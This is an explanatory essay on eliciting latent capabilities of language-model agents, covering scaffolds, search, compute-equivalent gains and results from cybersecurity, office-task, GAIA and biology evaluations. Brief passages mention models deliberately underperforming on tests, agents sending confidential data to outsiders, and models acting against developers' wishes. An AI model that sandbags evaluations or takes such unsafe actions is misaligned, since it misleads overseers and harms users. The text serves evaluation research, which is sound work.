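# Testing what an AI model can do when it is given tools, search and other aids

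## What does it mean for a model to have a capability it does not show?

A large language model is a program that reads text and writes more of it, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers, government institutes and independent groups test whether these models can, for example, repair a fault in a large program, answer graduate-level biology questions or carry out part of a cyberattack. In the simplest test, they ask the model a question and grade the reply. But many people now use models inside products that can search the web, run code and keep working on a task for hours. A model that fails a question in the simplest test may well get it right inside such a product.

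A latent capability is something a model can do with some realistic set of aids but does not show in a plain test. These aids are called augmentations, a term for anything added after the model's main training. Elicitation means finding the augmentations that make the model perform best. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced models, lists some common ones. Testers can write prompts that encourage the model to break a task down, give it a command line or internet access, pick the best of several answers, or have copies of the model criticise one another.

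### One run of an agent

A language model can only write text, so when it writes a request for a web page, another program has to open the page. That program, called the scaffold, sends the model prompts, runs its tool calls and determines when to stop. The model, scaffold and tools together make an agent, and one attempt by an agent at one task is a run.

Most scaffolds follow a pattern that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, tried out on Wikipedia. Their model had three commands. It could search for a page, which returned the first five sentences; look up a phrase on that page; or finish with an answer. Suppose the task is to give the birth year of the architect who designed the Sydney Opera House. A run might go like this:

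1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing the question, with a few worked examples that show how to use the commands.
2. The model writes a line of reasoning (it needs the architect's name first) and then a command to search for "Sydney Opera House".
3. The scaffold recognises the command, fetches the opening of the page and adds it to the end of the text so far.
4. The model receives this longer text, which now includes the name Jørn Utzon, and writes a second search command, for Utzon.
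5. The scaffold adds the opening of Utzon's page, which has his date of birth. The model writes the finish command with "1918", and the scaffold ends the run and passes the answer to a grader.

Yao and colleagues write the model's input at step *t* as the context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), where each *o* is an observation (what a tool returned) and each *a* is an action. The model produces the next action with probability π(aₜ | cₜ). A line of reasoning also counts as an action, but it affects nothing outside the text, so it lengthens the context without producing an observation. In this basic form, the context is the model's only record of the run, so an early mistake stays in the input to the end, and a long run can exceed the amount of text the model can read.

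Evaluators' software still works this way. The AI Security Institute's *ReAct Agent*, a manual page for its testing program Inspect, describes a loop that continues until the model calls a "submit" tool. If the model stops calling tools without submitting, the scaffold sends it a message telling it to continue. By default the agent gets one attempt at the answer, but the tester can allow more, have the scaffold retry a request that the model refused, and shorten old messages when the context fills up. A companion page, *Agent Basics*, tells testers always to cap the messages, tokens or time in a run, in case the model gets stuck in a loop. Changing any of these settings can turn a failed run into a successful one without changing the model.

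### One retrieval step

Each search in that run had several stages, which Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*. Before any question arrives, software splits a collection of documents into passages and indexes them. When a query comes in, a retriever scores the passages against it and ranks them. The scoring method that needs the least computation matches exact words, so a query about a "heart attack" can miss a passage that only says "myocardial infarction". Other methods compare numerical representations of meaning and catch more paraphrases. The system then adds the top-ranked passages to the model's input alongside the question, and the model, which is itself unchanged, uses both to write its answer.

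A research agent searches many times in one run. In the set-up of *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026), the agent issues a query, the search service returns a list of web documents, and a separate ranking program passes only a subset to the model. If a page ranks too low, the model can't use it at that step, even if it would have answered correctly with the page in front of it.

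Tang and colleagues distinguish systems by what controls the search. In a fixed pipeline, the designer decides in advance when retrieval happens, while in an agent, the model's output determines whether to search, what to search for and how often.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) further trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search Bing, follow links and quote passages. Human judges preferred the best version's answers to those of its human demonstrators 56% of the time. ReAct (2022) got its main results without extra training, from a handful of worked examples in the prompt. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to choose which tools to call and when, with a calculator and a search engine among the options, and found it often competitive with much larger models. Earlier retrieval systems typically searched once per question (*ITER*, 2026), while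 WebGPT and ReAct let the model search again after reading the results. WebGPT, ReAct and Toolformer are long out of date, but the loop of searching, reading and searching again is still in use.

### Performance and capability

Because the scaffold affects the result so much, a score from such a test measures the agent, not the model alone. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, states that a test of "an agent" is a test of the scaffold and model working together. Usage elsewhere is less consistent. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) was written because practitioners could not agree on what "harness" and "scaffold" mean. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models, counts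 versions with access to different tools as versions of the same model. The same score may therefore be reported as a model's in one document and an agent's in another.

Linguists and psychologists have long distinguished competence, an underlying ability, from performance, how that ability shows on a given occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test of whether she understands other people's false beliefs, but only because the wording of the question confused her. Similarly, a language model that has not been trained to follow instructions may be unable to reply in the format a test requires, yet still assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one.

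*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account on which a system has a capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". This is a sensible starting point, but it is unclear what it means for a language model to try, and the account doesn't specify which aids the system may use. Most people can multiply two eight-digit numbers with pencil and paper but not in their heads, so we can't say whether they "can multiply eight-digit numbers" without specifying whether they have pencil and paper.

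A workable definition therefore has to name the aids. Let A be the set of allowed augmentations. Each member of A is a complete set-up (a prompt, some tools, a scaffold, perhaps further training), and one member is the plain set-up with nothing added. Let b be a budget, in tokens, money or staff time, and let s(x) be the model's success rate on a given set of tasks under set-up x. The model's capability on those tasks, relative to A and b, is the highest success rate over all augmentations in A that cost no more than b:

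C(A, b) = max { s(x) : x in A, cost(x) ≤ b }

The elicitation gap is the difference between this and whatever score the evaluator actually measured:

gap = C(A, b) − measured score

Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of tasks without aids, 45% with a code interpreter, and 60% with both the interpreter and a planner, a component that makes the model write out a plan and revise it. If A holds just these three set-ups and the budget covers them all, the capability is 60%. The gap is then 40 percentage points for the test without aids and 15 for the test with the interpreter. If the planner exceeds the budget, the capability is 45% and the gap for the test without aids falls to 25 points. If the rules forbid code, the capability is 20% and there is no gap. All three capability figures are correct, each for its own rules and budget. The planner adds 15 points when the model already has the interpreter,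 but it might add nothing on its own, since a plan may not help a model that can't run code.

Adding set-ups to A or raising b can raise C but never lower it. Not everyone defines capability as a maximum, as C does. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines it by average performance over a range of prompts, which must stay above a baseline and hold up under small changes of wording. That definition is useful for predicting how a model will behave for ordinary users. The maximum is better for assessing misuse, because a person with bad intentions needs only one set-up that works.

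### Why a failure proves less than a success

In practice A is far too large to search, so an evaluator tries only a few set-ups. Sampling error aside, the best score among them is a lower bound on C(A, b) and doesn't show how much higher the capability could be. Sampling error is not trivial, since a score of 60% on 100 tasks has a standard error of about five points, and picking the best of many set-ups favours those that scored well by luck.

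Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a system that completes a task can do at least that much, but that failure is only weak evidence of inability. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they got the most out of the system. Their example is a cybersecurity benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded in 5% of cases of one type. With a new scaffold, the same model reached 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

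I would not want the asymmetry stated too neatly, though.

A success proves only that the model did that particular task with the aids it was given. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that a single pass does not establish a general ability, because the model may have guessed well or memorised the answer. Barnett and Thiergart add that success on a standard test set may not carry over to tasks outside it.

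A failure after weeks of serious work with good tools should lower our estimate of the model more than a failure after an afternoon, though neither proves that the model lacks the capability. But some failures come from flaws in the test. When Yao and colleagues read a sample of 50 failed runs on a question-answering benchmark, 29% contained a correct answer that did not exactly match the answer key. In another 23% the search had returned nothing useful, and the remaining 47% were errors of reasoning. Anthropic warns that with the strongest models, failing all of 100 runs is usually a sign that the task is broken.

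*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating every result as a lower bound and leaving a safety margin above it. The right margin depends a good deal on why the model failed.

### Four reasons a capability stays hidden

The simplest reason a model doesn't show a capability is that it lacks a tool or document. A model whose training ended last year cannot give yesterday's exchange rate from memory, however skilled it is, but it can look the rate up with a search engine. Sometimes a line of text is enough. METR (2024), an independent evaluator, includes the current date among the facts whose absence can make a run fail.

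A poor scaffold or a small budget can also hide a capability, even when the model has every tool it needs. METR gives the example of agent code that accidentally cuts off the task instructions. It calls such failures "spurious" and tells evaluators to fix them and rerun the task, or even count the run as a success. Other failures are harder to classify, such as those METR calls "tradeoffs". For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens before it finishes, but telling it to check less would hurt it on other tasks. "Real" failures have no obvious fix, though a scaffold that nobody has thought of yet might prevent even these. METR presents this scheme as informed guesswork without experimental support.

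Refusal also hides capabilities. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests can score zero on a test of dangerous knowledge even if it has that knowledge. Evaluators therefore ask for a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with requests that the released version would refuse. Deliberate underperformance, where a model does worse on a test than it could, hides capabilities too, and is much harder to detect because it can look just like inability.

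The last reason is that the model needs further training. GPT-3 could not have used the WebGPT browser without it, because it had never seen the command format. About 6,000 human demonstrations taught it the format, while Nakano and colleagues credit its reading comprehension to the original training. ReAct provides a cleaner comparison. With only examples in the prompt, it was the worst of four methods on two smaller models, of 8 and 62 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 3,000 examples, it was the best of the four, and the 8-billion-parameter model using it beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model.

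Does training on three thousand examples bring out an ability or teach a new one? *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. The definition used here allows further training whenever A includes it, so the budget b has to limit how much. With unlimited data and computing power, a developer could train almost any skill into a model, and C(A, b) would then reveal little about the original model. Most people would call an ability latent if three thousand examples were enough to produce it, though there is no sharp point at which a larger number would count as teaching a new one.

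### Whose use is under assessment

The right A depends on who will use the model. If its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public, or if a thief could plausibly get them, then A should include fine-tuning, as METR argues. If the developer keeps the weights secure and sells access, users cannot modify the model freely, but many of them will try many prompts and tools. The AI Security Institute adds that malicious users differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. In the invented case above, a lone user might use only the interpreter and get 45%, while an organised group builds the planner and gets 60%. A firm buying a customer-service product needs a much smaller A that includes only the tools and limits of that product.

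The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires its signatories to elicit a model's capabilities as well as the misuse actors relevant to each risk scenario could. They must also match the context in which they expect people to use the model, including equivalent scaffolds and tool access.

All of this assumes that a person is doing the eliciting. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* separates that case from one in which the tester stands in for the model and tries to find out what it might do if something in real use unlocked behaviour that the test did not. Testers can be compared with human users on labour and skill, and a hundred full-time testers probably outmatch a lone attacker. No such comparison is available for the model. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that under-elicitation is a much more serious problem for autonomous systems than for misuse, because a model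 acting against its developers' wishes might use abilities that no tester had found. For that risk, A would have to contain every strategy open to the model, and nobody knows how to list them all.

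## How much do tools and scaffolds change a model's score?

Ten points may be much harder to gain on one test than on another, so it is hard to compare a tool that helps with mathematics and a prompt that helps with reading. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. They asked how much more training compute (the computation that goes into training a model) a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without the aid. They called this ratio the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

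1. Take a model trained with an amount of compute C and measure its score p without the aid.
2. Measure the score p* of the same model with the aid.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that would bring a model without the aid up to p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Step 3 needs a curve that relates compute to score. The simplest assumption is that the score rises by the same number of points, b, each time compute grows tenfold:

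p(C) = a + b log₁₀ C

If the aid adds d points, C′ has to satisfy a + b log₁₀ C′ = a + b log₁₀ C + d. Cancelling a and rearranging gives log₁₀(C′/C) = d/b, so:

gain = C′/C = 10^(d/b)

Suppose ten times the training compute adds 15 points to a model's score on a test, and a tool adds 10. The tool then has the same effect as multiplying the training compute by 10^(10/15), or about 4.6, and this multiplier is its gain. If ten times the compute added only 5 points, the same tool would have a gain of 100. A large gain can therefore mean that the tool is very good, or just that extra training does little for this kind of task.

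Davidson and colleagues applied the formula to LATS, a scaffold that tries many sequences of actions and pursues the promising ones. On a question-answering benchmark, LATS scored 71 and ReAct scored 32, a difference of 39 points. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 15 points on the same benchmark with roughly ten times the training compute, so the formula gives a gain of 10^(39/15), or about 400. The slope is based on only two data points, and Davidson and colleagues call the estimate very uncertain.

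Often they gave only a lower bound, which doesn't require the curve. If a small model with the aid beats a larger model without it, the gain is at least the larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train as Toolformer, but Toolformer beat it on questions about facts, mathematics and dates, so Toolformer's gain on those questions was above 20. It showed no significant gain on translation, even though it had a translation tool.

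The aids fall into five types. The table gives one example of each, with the one-time compute it needs as a share of the original training compute and its running cost as a multiple of the cost without the aid.

| Type | Example | Estimated gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | over 20 on some tests, none on others | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | Worked examples of step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 |
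| Scaffolding | LATS, on programming problems | over 10 | none | about 80 |
| Choosing among solutions | A second model picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Data | Further training on a larger model's explanations | about 10 | about 2.5% | 1 |

Most of the aids surveyed had a gain above 5. Epoch AI, a research group that took part in the work, gives a typical range of 5 to 30 in its summary of the same title. The one-time compute needed for an aid never exceeded 10% of the original training compute and was often below 0.1%. This matters for safety because many people can afford to add a tool to a leading model even though they could never afford to train one.

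The individual estimates are weak, though. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on other researchers' published results, which were often meant to promote the method being measured. Some of the larger models in these comparisons had too little training data for their size, which makes the aids look better than they were. When Davidson and colleagues redid the estimate for step-by-step reasoning with newer models, the gains shrank. In another case the formula produced a gain of 1,200,000, and they acknowledge that some of their figures seem implausibly high. They also suspect that the gains from several aids do not multiply.

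A more basic problem is that C′ does not always exist. A model without a browser cannot read today's news, however much extra training it gets. For many agent tasks, the ratio C′/C is therefore undefined, and evaluators can only compare scores.

### Old scores that better agents overturned

The jump in GPT-4 Turbo's cybersecurity score that Barnett and Thiergart cite comes from Project Naptime at Google. Meta had published a test called CyberSecEval 2 and concluded that language models were still some way from doing well on it. Glazunov and Brand (2024) thought the set-up was unrealistically hard because the model had to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning. They let the model reason, gave it tools and let it check its work over as many as 16 steps.

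Glazunov and Brand's headline figures were a rise from 0.05 to 1.00 in one category of the test and from 0.24 to 0.76 in another. These compare Meta's published scores with the best of up to 20 attempts, so they mix the effect of the scaffold with the effect of trying again. Glazunov and Brand also reran Meta's set-up, which allows a fairer comparison. In the first category, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.02 to 0.71 on a single attempt and from 0.20 to 1.00 on 20 attempts, so most of the gain came from the scaffold. In the other category, the score rose only from 0.32 to 0.36 on a single attempt, but from 0.42 to 0.76 on 20. Some problems in that category had an unintended easy solution. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, the scaffold raised the 20-attempt score only from 0.32 to 0.55.

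Weaker models gained less. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 0.19 to 0.21 on twenty attempts in the first category. Glazunov and Brand suggest that smaller models struggle to carry out a long chain of tool calls without a mistake. But some of the apparent inability came from a vague prompt. Adding one sentence that stated what the task required raised the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, another small model, from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

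The same thing happened with InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 security puzzles at high-school level. GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 in the original 2023 study, and Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 in Google DeepMind's tests. A more elaborate agent called EnIGMA later solved 72 of 100. Then an agent built at Palisade Research solved 81 of 85, or 95%, in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024). It combined the ReAct loop with a planning step and some standard software, and had five attempts at each puzzle.

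The models, puzzles and numbers of attempts differ across these four results, so the scaffold alone does not explain the rise from 29% to 95%. The Palisade study provides a cleaner comparison. GPT-4o in a basic agent solved 43 of the 85 puzzles (51%), with ten attempts at each puzzle and up to 10 turns per attempt. In the final agent, where GPT-4o also did the planning that a stronger model otherwise did, it solved 79 (93%), with five attempts at each puzzle and up to 30 turns per attempt.

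No single part of the agent accounts for this difference. Turtayev and colleagues removed the parts of their best agent one at a time. It still solved 78 puzzles without the planning step, 78 without the extra software and 77 with only 10 turns. Of the changes to the agent itself, removing a feature that kept the model's commands in a valid format lowered the score most, to 73. They also noticed agents guessing answers that belonged to other puzzles, which suggests that some answers were in the training data. Having seen those answers would probably have helped the basic agent too, so it is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

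### A controlled comparison on GAIA

Both of those teams set out to beat an old score, and could keep changing the agent until they did. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, instead chose the scaffolds and wrote down his predictions before collecting data. GAIA is a benchmark of questions for a general assistant, which typically require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. He used 139 questions, 53 from the easiest level and 86 from the next, and tested five models on them with three scaffolds:

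- ReAct, the basic loop, with a single copy of the model.
- Planner-actor-rater, in which one copy of the model breaks the task down, another carries out the parts with tools, and a third reviews the progress and can ask for a revision.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model first writes a plan without any tools and then receives that plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out.

The study planned 6,255 runs, with three attempts at each question, and 5,907 finished. Many of the rest failed because Anthropic's service returned an error code that the testing software could not read. The error affected only the Claude models, and mostly the two scaffolds with a planner. Starace therefore reported the results in two ways, counting the affected runs as wrong and leaving them out. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst scaffold.

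| Model | Level 1, affected runs removed | Level 2, affected runs counted as wrong | Level 2, affected runs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The 28-point gap, the result most likely to be quoted, comes from Opus at Level 2, which answered 56% of questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater. Removing the affected runs means assuming they would have succeeded about as often as the others. Counting them as wrong halves the gap to 14 points, but this is too harsh because it means assuming they would all have failed. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points, or close to 28 if the fault affected runs more or less at random.

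Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. Among the Claude models, this held at Level 1 once he removed the affected runs: the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus. The prediction failed at Level 2, where Opus, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap. A statistical test across all five models confirmed that the scaffold's effect varied by model, but not in the direction he had predicted. A strong model may succeed with any scaffold on easy questions, while on harder ones only a strong model can make full use of a good scaffold. That would fit the Naptime results, but Starace says his data cannot establish why the effect varied.

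His other predictions also had little support in the results. He expected planner-actor-rater to beat ReAct at Level 2. It did so by 19 to 28 points for the Claude models, with the affected runs removed, but its advantage was only 6 points for Gemini and 2 for GPT-5.5, too small to distinguish from zero. He also expected planning in advance to help most on questions that came with a document to read. He found no reliable sign of this, but there were only 16 such questions.

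A flaw in the design makes the largest gaps hard to interpret. The two scaffolds with a planner had a search tool and a text editor, while ReAct had a web browser instead of the search tool and no editor. Comparisons with ReAct, including the 28-point gap for Opus, therefore measure the combined effect of the loop and the tools. The planner scaffolds shared the same tools, so a difference between them is better evidence about structure alone. Gemini scored 11 points higher at Level 2 with planner-then-executor (86%) than with planner-actor-rater (75%). Haiku scored 23% at Level 1 with planner-then-executor, far lower than with either of the other scaffolds. So structure alone matters for some models, but the study doesn't show that it can change a strong model's score by 28 points.

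Starace also turned off every model's reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. He had originally planned otherwise, but the cost of reasoning proved unpredictable in a pilot. A model that already plans for itself may gain less from a scaffold that makes it plan, so the gaps might be smaller with reasoning on.

### When the agent lacks instructions

The effect was much larger on ClawsBench, which tests office work in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, Google Docs and Google Drive. In *CLAWSBENCH*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) ran six models in an agent program called OpenClaw. Without what they call scaffolding, the models completed 0–8% of the ordinary tasks. With it, the top five completed 53–63% and the sixth, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, completed 39%.

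"Scaffolding" here means two texts given to the agent, not the program around the model, OpenClaw, which ran in both conditions. The first is a set of reference files that explain the commands for each service, which the agent opens when it needs them. The second is a prompt with ten rules, such as processing every item in a list and never leaking confidential information. Without these texts, the agents made up commands, which caused more than a thousand errors. Between 39% and 65% of the runs ended within three steps.

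Li and colleagues call the 0–8% an "information floor", meaning that the agents lacked information more than ability. An office worker who had never seen the software and had no manual might not do much better. Anyone who deployed such an agent would give it the instructions, so the score without them is a poor measure of what the model can do in an office.

The agent program mattered too, but mainly when the instructions were missing. GPT-5.4 completed 1% of the tasks in OpenClaw without the texts and 30% in Codex, OpenAI's own agent program, which comes with built-in descriptions of its tools. Once Li and colleagues added the texts, no model's success rate differed by more than 6 points between OpenClaw and its developer's program. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, either text alone was enough to reach roughly 55–60%, and adding the other then helped little, so an evaluator who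 tested only the second addition would have concluded that it was nearly worthless.

Li and colleagues wrote the ten rules after studying failures on much the same tasks, and they regard the improvement as an upper bound on how much the texts would help with new tasks. Because there were only 20 ordinary tasks, the 63% for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval from 42% to 82%. Even so, the increase from 0% to 63% is too large to be plausibly explained by sampling error.

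The texts made the agents more dangerous as well as more useful. On 24 further tasks that tempted the agents to do harm, such as sending confidential data to outsiders, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 0–4% to 7–23%. The agents had looked safe without the texts because they could hardly do anything.

### Does the scaffold matter more than the model?

Li and colleagues conclude that scaffold design accounts for more of the variation on their tasks than the choice of model does. *DeltaScience* (2026) reports a similar result on its set of scientific problems. Moving one model, HY4, from one scaffold to another added 11.0 points out of 100, while replacing a weaker model with HY4 inside a fixed scaffold added 5.1 points in one case and 6.0 in another. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a rise of 14 to 16 points for Grok 4 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark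 of software repairs, when the model ran in its developer's scaffold instead of a public one.

These results show that a scaffold can matter more than the difference between two similar models. They don't show that scaffolds matter more than models in general, because the answer depends on which models and scaffolds are compared. The five models that ClawsBench could not tell apart were all near the top of the field in early 2026. The choice of model would have mattered much more if Li and colleagues had included GPT-3, and the scaffold would have mattered much less if they had left out the condition without instructions.

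Small tests also exaggerate the effect, because noise creates a gap between the best and worst scores even when the scaffolds are equally good. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) used only 15 tasks and reports differences of up to 27 points, or four tasks, between scaffolds for the same model. None of the differences was statistically significant, and attempting each task only once introduced noise of about 13 points.

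### Small averages and large individual effects

The best evidence that scaffolds matter little comes from tests of safety. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four benchmarks, which cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the refusal of harmless requests. The models answered both directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers. Two of the scaffolds, ReAct and one that uses a second copy of the model as critic, each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as negligible. The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in the results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark.

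The third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered the share by 7.3 points. It splits a question into parts, gives them to separate copies of the model and merges their answers. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and the splitting step usually dropped the answer options, so the copies answered a different question from the one on the test. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that switching the same questions from multiple-choice to open-ended changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points even without a scaffold. Much of the 7.3-point drop may therefore reflect the change in format rather than a less safe model.

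The study provides limited evidence about capability because its questions were self-contained and its ReAct scaffold offered only a calculator, a notepad and a text search over the question itself. The models used a tool in about a quarter of the ReAct runs. A scaffold is unlikely to change much when the model already has everything it needs, whereas a GAIA question may be impossible to answer without the web.

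The averages also hide large changes in opposite directions. With map-reduce, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4 on the same questions. These are large changes for a factor that explains only 0.5% of the variation.

Part of the answer is in how the variation divides up. *MedicalHarness* (2026) sets out a method that splits it into the effect of the model, the effect of the scaffold, their interaction and the noise between repeated runs. The effect of a scaffold is its average score over all models minus the overall average. The interaction is whatever remains in the score of a particular pair after one subtracts the overall average and both of these effects. Take two invented models and two scaffolds:

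| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 |
| Model B | 40 | 60 |

Every row and column averages 50, so the scaffold and the model each have an average effect of zero. All of the variation comes from the interaction between them, but changing the scaffold still changes each model's score by 20 points. This is why *MedicalHarness* counts the interaction as part of the scaffold's share.

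The 0.5% also looks small because it is a share of the variation among single answers, each of which is either safe or unsafe. Most of that variation is between questions, so even a scaffold that lowers the average by seven points accounts for very little of it.

If scaffolds changed models' scores but not their order, the rankings would still be enough for many purposes. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested a related question, whether evaluators can save money by running only some of the tasks in a benchmark. Ndzomga set aside all the agents that used one scaffold, chose a subset of tasks with the help of the remaining agents, and then checked whether the subset ranked the unseen agents as the full benchmark did. With the best way of choosing tasks, the rank correlation was 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement, and about 90% of pairs came out in the right order. Predictions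 of the actual scores were much worse. The study did not test whether models keep the same order when the scaffold changes.

So a well-chosen subset of tasks can still rank agents whose scaffold is new. Ndzomga did not test whether model X still beats model Y after both change scaffolds, and most of his benchmarks had only two scaffolds each. Starace's figures allow that check for one pair, Gemini and Opus. With ReAct at Level 2, Gemini scored about 69% and Opus 56%. With planner-actor-rater, Gemini scored 75%, and Opus scored 84% with the runs affected by a fault in the testing software removed, but only about 70% with them counted as wrong. The order of the two models therefore flips only if those runs are removed.

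## What does access to search and documents add?

Starace's scaffolds differed in both their search tools and their structure, so we can't tell how much of the gap between them came from searching. An evaluator can isolate the effect of retrieval by keeping the model and scaffold fixed and changing only what the model can read.

### The same questions under three conditions

The evaluator asks the same questions under three conditions. With no documents, the model answers from memory. With live search, it can query a search engine and open pages. With documents supplied, the evaluator puts the passages needed to answer the questions in the input, so the model doesn't have to search for them.

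Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly with no documents, 55 with live search and 80 with documents supplied.

- Supplying the documents raises the score from 40 to 80, so 40 points were missing because the model lacked knowledge.
- The score with live search is 25 points below the score with documents supplied. This is the cost of failing to find the documents: the model didn't search, searched badly or never saw the right page because it ranked too low.
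- The model still fails 20 questions with the right text in front of it. It may have misread the text or reasoned badly, or the answer key may be wrong.

Search added 15 of the 40 points that the right documents could add. A better search tool might add up to 25 more without any change to the model, but it would not help with the last 20, which the model misses even with the right documents.

These are net figures. With live search, the model might correctly answer 20 questions it had missed without search, but miss 5 it had previously got right because it relied on a bad page instead of its own memory. The score would still rise by 15, and only a question-by-question comparison would show the 5 losses.

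Supplying documents takes the most work, because someone has to find the right passages for each question, and sometimes no passage contains the answer. Developers' published results usually compare only the first two conditions.

### Scores with and without search

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions across many subjects. Claude Mythos Preview answered 56.8% correctly without tools and 64.7% with them, according to a summary of Anthropic's results that is also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. A later model, Claude Mythos 5, scored 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them, according to a list of scores from its June 2026 *System Card*.

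The tools added 7.9 points for Mythos Preview and 5.5 for Mythos 5. These gains equal 18% of the questions that Mythos Preview failed without tools and 13% of those that Mythos 5 failed. Each score has a standard error of about one point, so the difference between the two gains may be noise. Mythos Preview could also run code and use up to 3 million tokens per question, so its 7.9-point gain is the effect of search, code and the token allowance combined. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the test.

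A better model without tools can outscore a weaker model that has them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* reports that the model behind ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code, set a record of 41.6% on the same test in July 2025. Mythos Preview scored 15 points higher without any tools.

The most detailed comparison for biology is in OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025). Deep research is an agent built on an early version of OpenAI's o3 model and trained to browse. OpenAI tested it with and without browsing on questions that serve as proxies for dangerous knowledge. One set comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a published multiple-choice test. Another covers tacit knowledge, which people normally learn only by working in a laboratory or talking to those who do. In a third, the model has to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol. The table combines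 OpenAI's figures with those for Humanity's Last Exam.

| Model | Test | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Humanity's Last Exam (with code too) | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Humanity's Last Exam (all tools) | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Deep research | WMDP, biology questions | 87% | 90% |
| Deep research | Tacit knowledge in biology | 68% | 72% |
| Deep research | Mistakes in laboratory protocols | 27% | 28% |
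| Deep research | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 68% | 68% |

The gains in biology are small, probably for more than one reason. On WMDP, the model could already answer most of the questions without browsing. It is a little surprising that browsing helped at all on the tacit-knowledge questions, which are designed to be hard to answer from published sources. On the protocol questions, the model scored far below the median expert's 42% even with web access. It either did not find the relevant pages or could not apply them, and only a test that supplied the documents could show which.

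Browsing seemed to help much more on public cybersecurity puzzles. The score on college-level ones rose from 55% to 91%, but OpenAI attributes the gain mainly to published solutions that the model found.

Refusals can completely hide the effect of search. On long-form questions about biological threats, the released versions of OpenAI's models refused and scored 0% on the steps that require physical work. A version without the final safety training scored above 20% in every category, even without browsing. Testing what retrieval adds to dangerous capabilities therefore requires a helpful-only model, which is trained to answer without refusing.

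OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives better evidence about which questions search helps with. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that a helpful-only version of the agent did better than o3 on tasks that depend on combining several sources, and about as well on other tasks. For one test, SecureBio picked ten very hard questions that call for a thorough literature search, such as ones whose answer appears in only one publication. The agent got 4 right, while o3 averaged 1.5. On 15 hard virology questions from another test, the agent failed, as o3 had.

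Ten questions is a very small sample, and SecureBio had chosen ones that o3 usually got wrong, which biases the comparison in favour of any model tested later. Still, the pattern makes sense, because search helps most when the answer is written down somewhere obscure. That benefit won't show up on a test made up of textbook questions. OpenAI decided to treat the agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

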